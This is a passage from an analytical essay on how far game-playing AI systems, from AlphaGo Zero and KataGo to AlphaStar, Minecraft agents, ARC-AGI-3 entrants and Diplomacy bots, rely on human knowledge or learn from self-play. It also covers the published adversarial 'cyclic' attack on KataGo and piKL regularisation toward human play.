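This comparison is between imitation alone and self-play alone. The human-trained network never practised against itself, so the result shows the limits of copying amateurs but is weak evidence about whether human games would harm a learner that used them only as a start. AlphaGo Master is closer to that case. It began with human games, then used the same reinforcement learning as AlphaGo Zero, and beat top professionals 60–0 online. The larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days and 29 million games of self-play, beat Master 89–11.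 But Master also had input features that people had designed for Go, and it used quick simulated games to help evaluate positions, so the match doesn't show how much of its disadvantage, if any, came from the human games.

The more famous result is even harder to interpret. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) against AlphaGo Lee's 48. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same set of games. Switching to a *residual* network, a design borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points, and combining the move and value networks into one added about 600 more. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four, so these two changes alone would produce a lopsided score.

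In *AlphaGo Zero*, published on DeepMind's website, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the method was more powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The experiments support the more modest conclusion that a head start from human games would probably have saved about a day at most, since the self-taught program overtook the imitator within a day. It took so little time only because the program could play games so quickly. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million.

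### What it rediscovered, and what people supplied

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused greedily on capturing stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups would survive. It found several joseki (standard corner sequences) that professionals use. Around 47 hours, its favourite was one common in professional play, but it later preferred a previously unknown variation.

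AlphaGo Zero didn't learn Go in the order that people do. A *ladder* is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other has only one way to escape each time, so the stones run diagonally across the board. Ladders are among the first things a beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that other Go programs also have trouble with ladders. A ladder has almost no branches, but it can last for dozens of moves and depend on a stone on the other side of the board. A person can skip the intermediate moves by tracing the diagonal. A program that has not learned this shortcut has to search through the whole sequence. So a concept that is easy to teach a person may be hard for a network to discover, even in a game that it will soon play better than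 any human.

People had also supplied more than the phrase "without human knowledge" suggests, and Silver and colleagues list most of it. They gave the program the exact rules of Go, which provided a perfect simulator, and an unambiguous way to decide the winner. The usual human scoring rules are not well defined if the players stop before the boundaries between territories are settled, so the team trained the program with the Tromp-Taylor rules, a version made for computers. They arranged the input as a grid to match the board and used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected. They also chose the learning algorithm and the network's design, and tuned the search with a network from a preliminary run.

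None of this is knowledge about where to put a stone, but much of it came from decades of research, some of it on Go itself. Researchers first introduced Monte Carlo tree search for Go programs. Earlier programs that learned Go by self-play, such as NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level. AlphaGo Zero's designers could leave out players' knowledge of Go because they could draw on so much earlier research on how to build a program that learns.

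### AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented two months later, applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It became superhuman at all three, and in Go it won 60 of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. Its success at chess and shogi was good evidence that the method was not tailored to Go. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the method did not produce a single program with broad ability.

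DeepMind's 2019 program MuZero searches without using the rules of the game. One part of its network turns the position into an internal description, another predicts how that description will change after a given move, and a third estimates good moves and the likely result. The search uses these predictions to look ahead. The network is trained only to make predictions that are useful for choosing moves, so the internal description doesn't have to correspond to a board that a person would recognise. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also learned to play Atari video games.

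MuZero still needed to practise in an exact version of each game, which allowed only legal moves and gave the result. It shows that a system can learn how its environment works without being given the rules, if it can act there easily and often. That is a large step beyond AlphaGo Zero, but it would not help much with the cancer treatments discussed in the first section.

All this practice took a lot of computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run used about 41 TPU-years, equivalent to one chip running for 41 years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of the method, used about 74 years of work by graphics processors (GPUs). Wu's own program, KataGo, also began with random play and used no human games. It surpassed ELF's final version after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years, around a fiftieth of the computation ELF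 used.

To find out where the savings came from, Wu removed one technique at a time and measured how much longer a two-day training run would need to reach the same strength.

| What Wu removed | Training time needed |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who owns each point | 1.65 times as long |
| A layer that summarises the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Input features and small optimisations designed for Go | 1.55 times |
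| Mixing quick and thorough searches | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forcing some exploration, then leaving it out of the training targets | 1.25 times |

The features designed for Go mark, among other things, which stones a ladder can capture and which groups are nearly surrounded. These are human concepts, and together with the small optimisations they reduce training time by about a third. This supports the efficiency claim, but it is a small part of the fiftyfold saving. The six factors multiply to only about 9. Wu suspects that this figure is too low, because several techniques became more useful as training went on, and attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering.

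Predicting who will own each point is a mixed case. The information comes from the rules, but a person thought of using it, although a program could in principle have done so. A network trained only on the fact that it lost must infer which part of the board caused the loss. If it is also trained on the fate of every point, it can find the region it misjudged. The value of such ideas also depends on the game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions that the same division of computing between long searches and additional games may not work as well in chess.

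### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2017

AlphaGo Zero revived the 2008 debate over whether ability depends more on architecture or on accumulated content. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that the program supported his side. As in his reply to Chollet, he stressed that it had "entirely discarded" centuries of human Go knowledge and played better. On his reading of Hanson, the need for accumulated knowledge was supposed to prevent any single AI project from advancing very fast. It did not do so in Go, where computers went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far out of reach in about two years, without any AI improving its own design.

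Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, which makes self-play possible. He expected the other side to fall back on the claim that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast thinker could not learn quickly. He wanted them to write this assumption down so that people could watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that he had never denied the power of simple, general tools. Computers already had superhuman ways to sort lists, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions from simple mathematics. AlphaGo Zero added one more such tool. But most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, in which architecture matters much less than a large amount of detail. The 2008 debate concerned tasks about as varied as the whole economy, so one narrow success could do little to settle it. He thought the best evidence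 would be how complex the strongest broad systems turned out to be, and admitted that neither view was easy to prove wrong.

Hanson is right about breadth, but his comparison with sorting lists understates the result. Many people had expected Go, unlike sorting, to require centuries of accumulated wisdom, and earlier programs had relied on a complicated mixture of expert games and hand-designed features. AlphaGo Zero replaced that mixture with something simpler, which should make us less confident that other fields need all the expertise people bring to them. But Go involves no slow experiments, so the assumption Yudkowsky asked his opponents to write down remains reasonable for medicine.

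KataGo complicates the lesson further. Yudkowsky had said that DeepMind's lead came from special chips or private expertise. Within two years Wu, who worked at a trading firm, had surpassed Facebook's version with KataGo, using a few dozen ordinary processors. He did it with half a dozen modest improvements, several taken from other people's Go programs and image networks. This looks much like Hanson's account of progress, in which a community accumulates many small insights, though these insights were about training networks rather than playing Go.

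### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, so that KataGo lost under the scoring rules for computers. The team then blocked this tactic with a hand-written rule and trained again.

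Training the second adversary took less than 15 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without searching. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary still won 95.7 per cent. It won 36 of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Yet the adversary was a poor player, and the novice on the team beat it.

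The adversary's method is simple enough for people to use. The attacker builds a small group that looks dead and lures KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring. Then the attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until just before the capture. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

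Wu hypothesises that the error comes from how the network counts a group's *liberties*, the empty points next to it. A group with no liberties is captured. The network works out a group's liberties by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round, and the network can't detect that it has returned to stones it has already counted. It would then count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. When they changed a single stone to break a ring while leaving the state of the game almost the same, the network's evaluation changed dramatically.

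KataGo may lack a concept that every human player has, that of a connected group whose liberties count once whatever its shape. The results of retraining it after the attack became known make this more plausible. Wu spent hours adding examples by hand, including pairs of similar rings with different numbers of liberties, and from December 2022 about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's practice games started from such positions. The original adversary soon won almost no games. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of its games against an updated KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that another version of the adversary won 56 per cent against the network of May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. If the retraining had taught KataGo the general rule, it should not have misjudged a ring of a slightly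 different shape.

Still, a more ordinary explanation is that rings are very rare in normal play, and networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on. Image classifiers learn from labels that people supply, yet they make comparable mistakes when someone alters a picture slightly. More search also helps. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move, it chose a winning move in eight after searching 500,000 positions, but in five harder cases it still chose wrongly after a billion.

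The two explanations are compatible, since a network that rarely encounters rings in training gets little pressure to learn a rule that covers them. Neither implies that training on human games would have prevented the problem. Those games contain few rings too, and professionals had practiced against KataGo for years without, as far as anyone knows, exploiting this weakness. The direct test would be to attack a network trained only on human games, which Wang and colleagues did not do. The rule itself probably protects human players, because a teacher can state it in a sentence and a beginner can apply it to a shape she has never seen. Wu did give KataGo a little of this knowledge by marking stones with one, two or three liberties in its original input, but a large ring can be doomed while it still has more than three.

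## StarCraft, Minecraft and unfamiliar games: when blind exploration is too slow

Two programs that play Go at random still finish their games, and one of them wins, so AlphaGo Zero had results to learn from as soon as it started. In many other tasks, random behaviour almost never earns a reward, or it leads to a mediocre strategy that any small change makes worse. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in video games, where they have got around it with recordings of human players, hand-designed rewards, or both.

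### The arithmetic of exploration

Suppose a task takes 12 steps and offers ten options at each, only one of which is right. If the learner gets a reward only at the end, it needs about a trillion random tries on average. If it gets a reward after each correct step and can continue from there, it needs about ten tries per step, or 120 in total. A single demonstration shows it all 12 correct choices.

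A few intermediate rewards can greatly reduce the number of tries a learner needs. With k evenly spaced rewards, and a learner that can continue from the last one it reached, the number of tries is about k × 10^(12/k). Adding one reward at the halfway point cuts a trillion tries to two million, which is a far larger reduction than all later rewards can add together. Six rewards cut the number to 600, and twelve cut it to 120.

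Such rewards depend on human knowledge. Whoever sets them has to know that step six is on the way to the goal, and they usually know because people have done the task before.

The calculation also assumes that a right choice improves the results as soon as the learner makes it. In a strategy game, a good plan can do worse than a mediocre one until the learner has practised it. In that case, rewarding every improvement leads the learner away from the good plan.

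### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, put up buildings and command armies in real time, and neither can see most of what the other is doing. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) estimates that AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. A game lasts around ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, and the result is scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

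They give an example of a good plan that looks bad at first. Imagine a program that has learned to fight reasonably well with ground units. If it builds a few aircraft and uses them clumsily, it will lose more often, so reinforcement learning will discourage aircraft. It would discover that aircraft are worth building only if it handled them well over thousands of steps, which it is very unlikely to do by chance.

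To get past this, the team first trained AlphaStar to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games (replays) by people in roughly the top 22 per cent. They then trained it further on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. Reinforcement learning started from the resulting network, but the human games still influenced it. AlphaStar received a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. In some games it also earned extra reward for following a plan taken from a human replay, such as the order in which the player built the first 20 buildings and units.

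AlphaStar practised in a league against current and past versions of itself and against *exploiters*, programs trained to find its weaknesses. The league was meant to keep AlphaStar from repeatedly forgetting how to beat one strategy as it learned to beat another. This stage still relied on human knowledge, because many exploiters periodically restarted from the network trained to imitate human games.

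In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues tested how much each use of human data contributed. They used one map, had both players use the same one of the game's three races, and limited training to 10 billion steps. On the rating scale, a program that never acts gets 0 and the easiest opponent built into the game gets 418.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
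| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for moving away from it | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human plans | 1,540 |

The version without human data played worse than the easiest built-in opponent. Starting from human play and then leaving the program free to improve added only 84 points over imitation alone. Keeping it close to human play while it practised added another 380. In this experiment, human games gave the program a starting point and continued to guide its search long after it could play.

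The result is weaker evidence about the limits of learning from scratch. Training was long but fixed at ten billion steps, perhaps six million games at AlphaStar's usual pace. The team had also chosen the parts of the network by how well they worked for imitation, which may have put the version without human data at a disadvantage. That version learned from wins and losses alone, and hand-designed rewards in place of the human games might have closed much of the gap.

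AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee after only 4.9 million games, so the number of games does not explain the difference. AlphaGo Zero could also learn from its own search. AlphaStar did not search, partly because a StarCraft player sees too little of the game to predict it accurately.

In games against people on the official server, the imitation network had an average rating of 3,699, above 84 per cent of ranked players. After reinforcement learning, the final version was rated between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on the race it played. This placed it above 99.8 per cent of ranked players and well above most of those it had copied.

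The success of imitation surprised some researchers. *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* explains why Irpan had expected it to fail in such a long game. An agent that makes a small mistake while imitating people ends up in a situation those people rarely faced, where it is more likely to make another. Suppose it goes wrong with probability ε at each step and plays uselessly from then on. Over T steps, it wastes about εT²/2 steps on average, as long as εT is small. If ε is one in a thousand, that is about 0.05 steps of a 10-step task but 5 steps of a 100-step task. Irpan suspects that the replays avoided this problem because they came from many players of different skill, and so included many mistakes and recoveries.

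He also argues more generally that in reinforcement learning "the gap between blank-slate and pretty-good" is larger than the gap between pretty good and professional. An early AlphaStar beat one professional after about a week of training and a stronger one after about another week, but the research had taken nearly three years to get that far. On this view, human data matters most at the beginning, where learning from scratch is weakest. The ablation supports this but suggests that human data is needed for longer than Irpan's account implies.

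DeepMind's article *AlphaStar* (2019) states that even with the league, there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge. But it also quotes a professional player, Diego Schwimer, who found the system's play "unimaginably unusual". Staying fairly close to human play evidently did not prevent the system from finding its own strategies. Whether the penalty kept it from finding better ones is unknown, because there was no strong version without human data to compare it with.

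A smaller project at Tencent needed even more help from people. For *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used 288 graphics processors, while AlphaStar had used 3,072 cores of Google's specialised chips. They started from 309,571 replays and first tried to follow DeepMind's method, but within five days the programs in their league had nearly stopped trying different strategies. So they trained six extra starting networks on replays that featured particular units or tactics, and wrote a few rules by hand.

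One of these rules specified which building the program should prepare when it detected signs of an enemy air attack. A person learns this by reading the description of each unit and checking it in a few matches. Han and colleagues explain that learning it by trial and error takes an enormous number of games, because the decision comes up perhaps once in thousands of steps. With these additions, their program won 14 of 15 games against three strong amateurs. This is good evidence for the efficiency claim, and it shows that a team with less computing power had to supply more human knowledge.

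### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, by playing against itself, without using human games. In April 2019 it beat OG, the world champions. It also won 99.4 per cent of its games against the public online, though under simplified rules and with a limited choice of characters (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

A game of Dota 2 usually lasts over half an hour, so a win or loss alone is weak evidence of whether any one decision was good. OpenAI's researchers therefore wrote a reward that also counted gaining gold and experience points, staying alive and destroying enemy towers. Players watch these same things to tell who is ahead. The researchers also subtracted the other team's reward, because otherwise both teams could have done well by peacefully collecting gold.

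Killing a powerful monster called Roshan brings a valuable prize, but it usually takes several heroes working together, and heroes that wander at random hardly ever manage it. The researchers therefore changed the game during training, giving Roshan a random amount of health. Sometimes it was weak enough for the heroes to kill by accident, and they could then learn that the prize was worth the effort. This made the reward easier to reach without showing the program how anyone plays.

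OpenAI Five therefore shows that a program can beat professionals at a long, complicated game without copying people, but not that it could have done so without what people knew about Dota 2. Vinyals and colleagues point out that it also had hard-coded routines for some parts of the game and, unlike AlphaStar, did not have to look through a camera that shows only part of the map. Training also took a lot of hardware, which Han and colleagues put at 1,536 graphics processors and 172,800 processor cores. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played different games under different restrictions, so we cannot tell from their results whether replays or hand-designed rewards help more.

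### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft allows a closer comparison because two programs attempted much the same task. The player starts with nothing in a world made of blocks and can dig, build and make tools. To get a diamond, the player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, find and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe and then dig deep underground. The player can't skip stages, because a stone pickaxe, for example, can't collect a diamond.

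OpenAI's *Video PreTraining* (Baker and colleagues, 2022) learned from videos of people playing Minecraft. Online videos show the screen but not which keys the player pressed, so the team first paid people to play for about 2,000 hours and recorded their keyboard and mouse input. The team used these recordings to train a network to work out the action between one frame and the next. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do, because the network can look at later frames as well as earlier ones. The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned to imitate the labelled play.

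The program then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for collecting or making the items that lead up to a diamond pickaxe. As with AlphaStar, a penalty kept the program from moving too far from what it had learned by imitation. After this training, it found diamonds in about 20 per cent of its ten-minute games and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. A program that began the same reinforcement learning from random behaviour received almost no reward and never learned to collect wood reliably.

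DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, collected diamonds in Minecraft without any human videos. It learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action and how much reward will follow, and practises on short sequences the model generates. It resembles MuZero, but uses the predictions to train its behaviour instead of searching ahead before each move. The same settings worked on more than 150 other tasks, so the team had not tuned the method to Minecraft.

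| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human play | About 70,000 hours of video, plus 2,000 hours with recorded keys | None |
| Reward | Items on the way to a diamond pickaxe | One point for each of 12 items, ending with a diamond |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Short list of commands, including ready-made crafting |
| Length of a game | 10 minutes, or 12,000 steps | Up to 30 minutes, or 36,000 steps |
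| Diamonds | In about 20 per cent of games | Rare, but found by every run in the *Nature* paper |

Each DreamerV3 run trained for 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, which is a fiftieth of the video that OpenAI used. A single graphics processor could do this training in under three weeks. But diamonds were rare in the 2023 preprint, where 24 of 40 runs found at least one and all the runs together found them in only 50 games. No game could last more than 36,000 steps, so the 40 runs must have played at least 111,000 games, and fewer than one in 2,000 produced a diamond. In the later paper, every run found diamonds.

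The programs also had different controls. A person makes a pickaxe by opening a menu and dragging materials into the right pattern, and Video PreTraining had to do the same with a mouse. DreamerV3 could make one with a single command. Its team also made blocks break faster, because a program that still acts mostly at random rarely holds a button down long enough to break one. Both changes shorten the sequences of actions that the program has to find by chance.

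The list of 12 items also contains human knowledge, because the people who wrote it knew that wood leads to a table, a table to a pickaxe and so on. The items work like the intermediate rewards in the calculation above, except that reaching each one takes many actions. DreamerV3 shows that a program can find a diamond without human demonstrations, but it had the order of the stages, which is much of what a new player would ask a friend. A fairer test of efficiency would give DreamerV3 OpenAI's controls, or add human videos to its training and change nothing else.

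### What people bring to a new game

People usually learn a new video game within minutes, much faster than a system that learns from scratch, but they draw on what they already know. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much players rely on this knowledge, using a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids monsters and spikes, and picks up a key to open a door. People who had never seen the game finished it in about two minutes.

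The researchers then changed how the game looked but kept the task the same, and gave each version to new players. When plain coloured blocks replaced the familiar pictures, people could no longer tell that one thing was a key and another would kill them, and they took about twice as long. In other versions, objects did not stand out from the background, or things that worked alike no longer looked alike. With these changes combined, people took more than 20 minutes.

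A reinforcement-learning program needed about four million actions for the original game, compared with about 3,000 for a person. Removing the familiar pictures made little difference to the program because it had no prior knowledge of what they showed. So a large part of the human advantage in a new game comes from knowledge people already have. This includes cultural knowledge, such as what a key is for, and more basic expectations about objects, which may come from evolution or early childhood. The experiment cannot separate these sources. It also doesn't put a person in the program's position, since a player faced with meaningless patterns can still reason, remember and guess that the game has a goal.

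### Games without instructions

François Chollet, who argued in 2017 that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on tasks they have not seen. In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, which the player changes by pressing a few keys or clicking. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go".

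The designers did keep what psychologists call *core knowledge*, such as the expectation that objects persist, collide and fall. They removed the kind of knowledge that Dubey's players could manage fairly well without, and kept most of what those players badly needed. ARC Prize reports that people can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it on their first attempt.

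In the summer of 2025 the foundation had held a contest on an early version. The winner, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network that learned during play which actions would change the picture, so it could avoid the others. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that in one game StochasticGoose made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned where to click. StochasticGoose scored 12.58 per cent and completed 18 levels across three hidden games in 255,964 actions. The runner-up built a map of the situations it had reached and completed 13 levels in 109,108 actions.

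These totals are huge, given that 600 actions were enough for most people in the public games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that the limits allowed a program up to 96,000 steps in each hidden game. An entry that used a language model completed only five levels, fewer than StochasticGoose, which didn't use one. But it took only 11,890 actions in all, or about 2,400 per completed level, compared with 14,200 for StochasticGoose.

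ARC Prize decided that some of the early games had been "too friendly to random search". For the full release it rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, which is the chance of guessing four steps in a row with ten options at each. The scoring also penalises wasted moves. If a person needs h actions for a level and the program needs a, the program scores (h/a)² for that level, with only a small bonus for beating the person. A program that takes ten times as many actions as the person scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a run ends when the program has used five times the usual human number of actions.

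Language models did terribly at first. In the April 2026 revision of the paper, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50 per cent, and the others scored between 0.10 and 0.40. A model could finish some levels and still score this low. In a game with five levels, the first counts for a fifteenth of the total, so a program that finished only that level in every game, using four times as many actions as a human, would score about 0.4 per cent. But the models were clearly far worse than untrained people at working out an unfamiliar game.

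Six months later this was no longer true. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, compared with 0.43 per cent for the model before it. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The model took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

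The two scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that passes the game to the model and determines what it can remember. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent in an earlier test by OpenAI. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to everyone and were not made for the benchmark. The higher score seems more appropriate for comparing the model with people, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, while the lower one is better for comparing models with each other.

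Some of the early difficulty may have come from trouble with pictures and space rather than with exploration. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 per cent, cleared every level of five text games that imitate public ARC-AGI-3 games. This suggests that the model could often work out the rules. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, though, and some of the spatial puzzles could not be reproduced in text. ARC Prize had argued that seeing the grid was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game with a hand-designed harness. The same harness left it at 0 on another game. The hand-made strategies may have made up for poor spatial reasoning in the first game, so the result does not rule out trouble with pictures and space.

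A more serious doubt is whether the games were still unfamiliar. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra came out after the format became public, so their developers could have trained them on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games, Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common ideas, before making a move, but it scored lower than the older model on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Practice on similar games could explain this pattern, but ARC Prize credits the improvement to better reasoning, and Anthropic has not explained it. Both practice and better reasoning may have contributed.

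Language models are also odd evidence about learning without human knowledge, because they had learned from an enormous amount of language and culture, which the games leave out. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of a game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. Opus 5 turned some puzzles into algebra. Nobody had told the models how these games worked, but people had developed logic and algebra and written about them. If these tools explain the models' success, general ways of thinking learned from people can help even in games where human facts are no use.

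To test this, researchers would have to compare the models with a system that had practised on a huge variety of games but never learned from human text. StochasticGoose is a poor substitute because it was a small network that used far less computing power, and its score of 12.58 per cent was measured on easier games with a different scoring method.

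## Diplomacy and cooperative games: why partners need shared conventions

Go and StarCraft II are two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. There is a good mathematical reason to trust self-play in such games. Each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does, and suitable forms of self-play approach this strategy given enough computing power. In a balanced game, a player who uses it will not lose on average. Real programs fall short of it, as the cyclic attack on KataGo showed, but in principle they can play well without seeing how people play.

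A program that works with a partner has no such guarantee. Carroll, Shah and colleagues explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that an opponent's mistake helps the program, but a partner's mistake hurts both partners. In one of their examples, a program chooses a path worth 8 points if its partner makes the best reply. The partner replies differently, and they get 1 point, the worst result in the game.

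The partner may not even have made a mistake. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass equally well if both keep left or both keep right. A *convention* is a shared choice among several equally good ones, which works only because others make it too. Game theorists call a combination of strategies an *equilibrium* if nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. Both keeping left is one equilibrium, and both keeping right is another. A two-player contest can also have many equilibria, but they are all worth the same, and a strategy from one is safe against an opponent who follows another. But in the corridor, a person who keeps left will bump into a person who keeps right. More computing doesn't help them choose the same side, because nothing about the corridor favours either one.

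### A self-taught Diplomacy player

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. The first to control 18 wins. Everyone writes down their orders and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another unit's move, including another player's, and it is very hard to win without such help. In *no-press* Diplomacy, the players can't talk, so they can show what they want only through their orders.

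In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without human games or hand-designed rewards. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn, so random exploration rarely finds a good one. DORA took sets of orders that it already rated highly, changed the orders of a few neighbouring units, and kept the new version if it did better. This worked much better than trying random orders, but it relied on the researchers' idea that nearby units need to act together.

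DORA's first test was a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It scored 87 per cent in 26 games against top players, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck, even though the players could practise against it beforehand. A program trained specifically to exploit it won at least 85 per cent of its games against DORA. Even so, superhuman play in two-player Diplomacy evidently doesn't require human data.

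The seven-player game went differently. Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of a program in a game with six copies of another. If nobody wins outright, a player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent each. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead.

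| Single player | Six others | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Program that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA's 11 per cent is hard to explain by weakness alone, because if SearchBot were simply the stronger player, it should have done better among six DORAs. The clearest evidence comes from two DORAs trained by the same method from different random starting points. Each did badly among copies of the other, probably because they had settled on incompatible conventions. When two allies attack a province, for example, it may not matter which one moves and which supports, but their orders must match exactly. A player who expects the opposite arrangement will keep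 issuing useless orders.

The program that started from human games did very well among SearchBots and very badly among DORAs. Bakhtin and colleagues got their best results by stopping its training early and continuing to use the original human-trained network to propose its moves. Longer or freer self-play would probably have moved it further from the way people play.

### The price of departing from human play

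Researchers can limit this drift by making the program pay for it. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method of this kind, called piKL. A network first learns to imitate people. Let τ(a) be the probability it gives to a person choosing action a, let Q(a) be the average result of that action, and let π(a) be the probability that the program chooses it. The program then picks the π that maximises

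Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·Σ π(a)·ln(π(a)/τ(a)).

The first sum is the program's expected result. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero if the program plays exactly as people do and grows as it favours actions that people seldom choose. The number λ sets how heavily departures from human play count against the expected result.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the program can make one action more likely only by making others less likely. At the best π, no such trade improves the total, which means that a small increase in probability has the same effect for every action. Taking the derivative with respect to π(a) gives

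Q(a) − λ·ln(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ = constant.

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ),

where the sign ∝ means that the program must still rescale the values so that they add up to 1. If λ is very large, the program imitates people. If λ is close to zero, it cares only about the result.

Suppose two conventions, A and B, are equally good, and partners score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Ninety per cent of people use A. A program that taught itself B will score 0.1 on average with people. For a program that knows how people play, Q is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. With λ at 0.2, the weight of A is 0.9 × exp(4.5), or about 81, and the weight of B is 0.1 × exp(0.5), or about 0.16, so the program plays A about 99.8 per cent of the time and scores about 0.9. If it copied people exactly, it would score only 0.82, because it would play B one time in ten.

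This example is a little too easy, because Q already contains the information about people, so a program that chose the higher Q would also score 0.9. The penalty matters more in self-play, where the partners are copies of the program. If they all play B, B scores 1 and A scores 0, so without a penalty they will keep playing B. With λ at 0.2, each copy's best choice is to play A about 6 per cent of the time, because people prefer A. That makes A slightly more rewarding for the other copies, so they play it more, and after seven rounds they play A about 93 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is too weak, and they stay with B.

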